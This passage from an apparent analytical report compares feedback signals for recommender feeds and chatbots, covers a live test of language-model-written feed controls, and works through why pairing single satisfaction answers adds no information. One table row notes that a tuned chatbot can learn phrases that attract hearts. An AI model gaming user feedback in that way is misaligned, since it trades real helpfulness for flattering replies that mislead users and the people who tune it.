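The live test ran for several months in the US and Canada. Users could only tap short options that a language model had written for each post, such as a subtopic they wanted less of, so the test did not cover typed or spoken wishes. Compared with the existing feed, the full system reduced dismissed posts by 1.70 per cent and disliked posts by 2.74 per cent. Offering the new options without changing the ranking produced no significant reduction in either. The reductions therefore came from acting on people's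 wishes, but the test did not compare versions with and without DPO.

### How the signals compare

| Signal | Coverage | Main bias | Delay | How people or models can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and watch time | Nearly every view | Favours what users see first and what grabs attention | Seconds | Creators can use misleading titles |
| Questionnaire answers | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 views on Kuaishou | Depends on who answers and on the wording | Seconds, while the video plays | Hard for outsiders, but the company chooses the question |
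| Hearts on replies | About 1 in 1,000 on Meta's chatbot | Favours warm replies and endings | Often the end of a conversation | The tuned model can learn phrases that attract them |
| Controls and written wishes | A few per cent of users at most | Reflects users who make the effort | Immediate effect, but wishes can go out of date | Groups can report or block content together to demote it for others |

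Low use of a control is weak evidence that people are content with the default. In 2021, Meta found that only 0.72 per cent of users chose to hide the number of likes on posts, but when it hid them by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. The number of people with hidden likes therefore depended heavily on the default.

Users' written preferences contain information that is missing from their behaviour. Meta's existing model for predicting "Show Less" taps gave similar scores to posts that matched a user's profile and posts that did not (0.208 and 0.199 respectively at the 90th percentile).

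Platforms can combine these signals, and even rare ones can help. Facebook trained a model on negative feedback, such as closing a post, and used its predictions to rank posts. The share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3 per cent, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. I would start with negative feedback, since users already give it without a questionnaire, and keep a small random survey to check the results.

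### Pairs made from single answers

Users don't choose between two outputs in any of the three systems. EASQ pairs a video that a user found satisfying with another that got a "dissatisfied" answer. Shape Your Feed builds pairs from actions on single posts and from language models' judgements. Han and colleagues' model of hearts uses no pairs. The only human comparisons in their system come from paid annotators, who chose between replies to train the helpfulness and safety reward models.

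Converting single answers into pairs adds no information. Suppose 80 per cent of viewers are satisfied with video A and 50 per cent with video B, and their answers are independent. The table shows what happens when one answer about each video is drawn at random.

| Answers | Chance | Resulting pair |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with A, dissatisfied with B | 40% | A over B |
| Dissatisfied with A, satisfied with B | 10% | B over A |
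| Satisfied with both | 40% | None |
| Dissatisfied with both | 10% | None |

A wins 80 per cent of the resulting pairs. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a score difference of log 4, or 1.39, which equals the difference between the two videos' log odds of a "satisfied" answer. A model that predicted satisfaction for each video separately would therefore learn the same order.

The 80 per cent is also not the share of people who prefer A, because half the draws produce no pair. These include the 40 per cent of all draws in which both answers are "satisfied", and many of those viewers might like B better. Pairing answers from the same user would at least hold that person's standards constant. But at Kuaishou's response rate, someone who watches 100 videos a day would give fewer than one answer every 100 days on average, so such pairs would be very rare.
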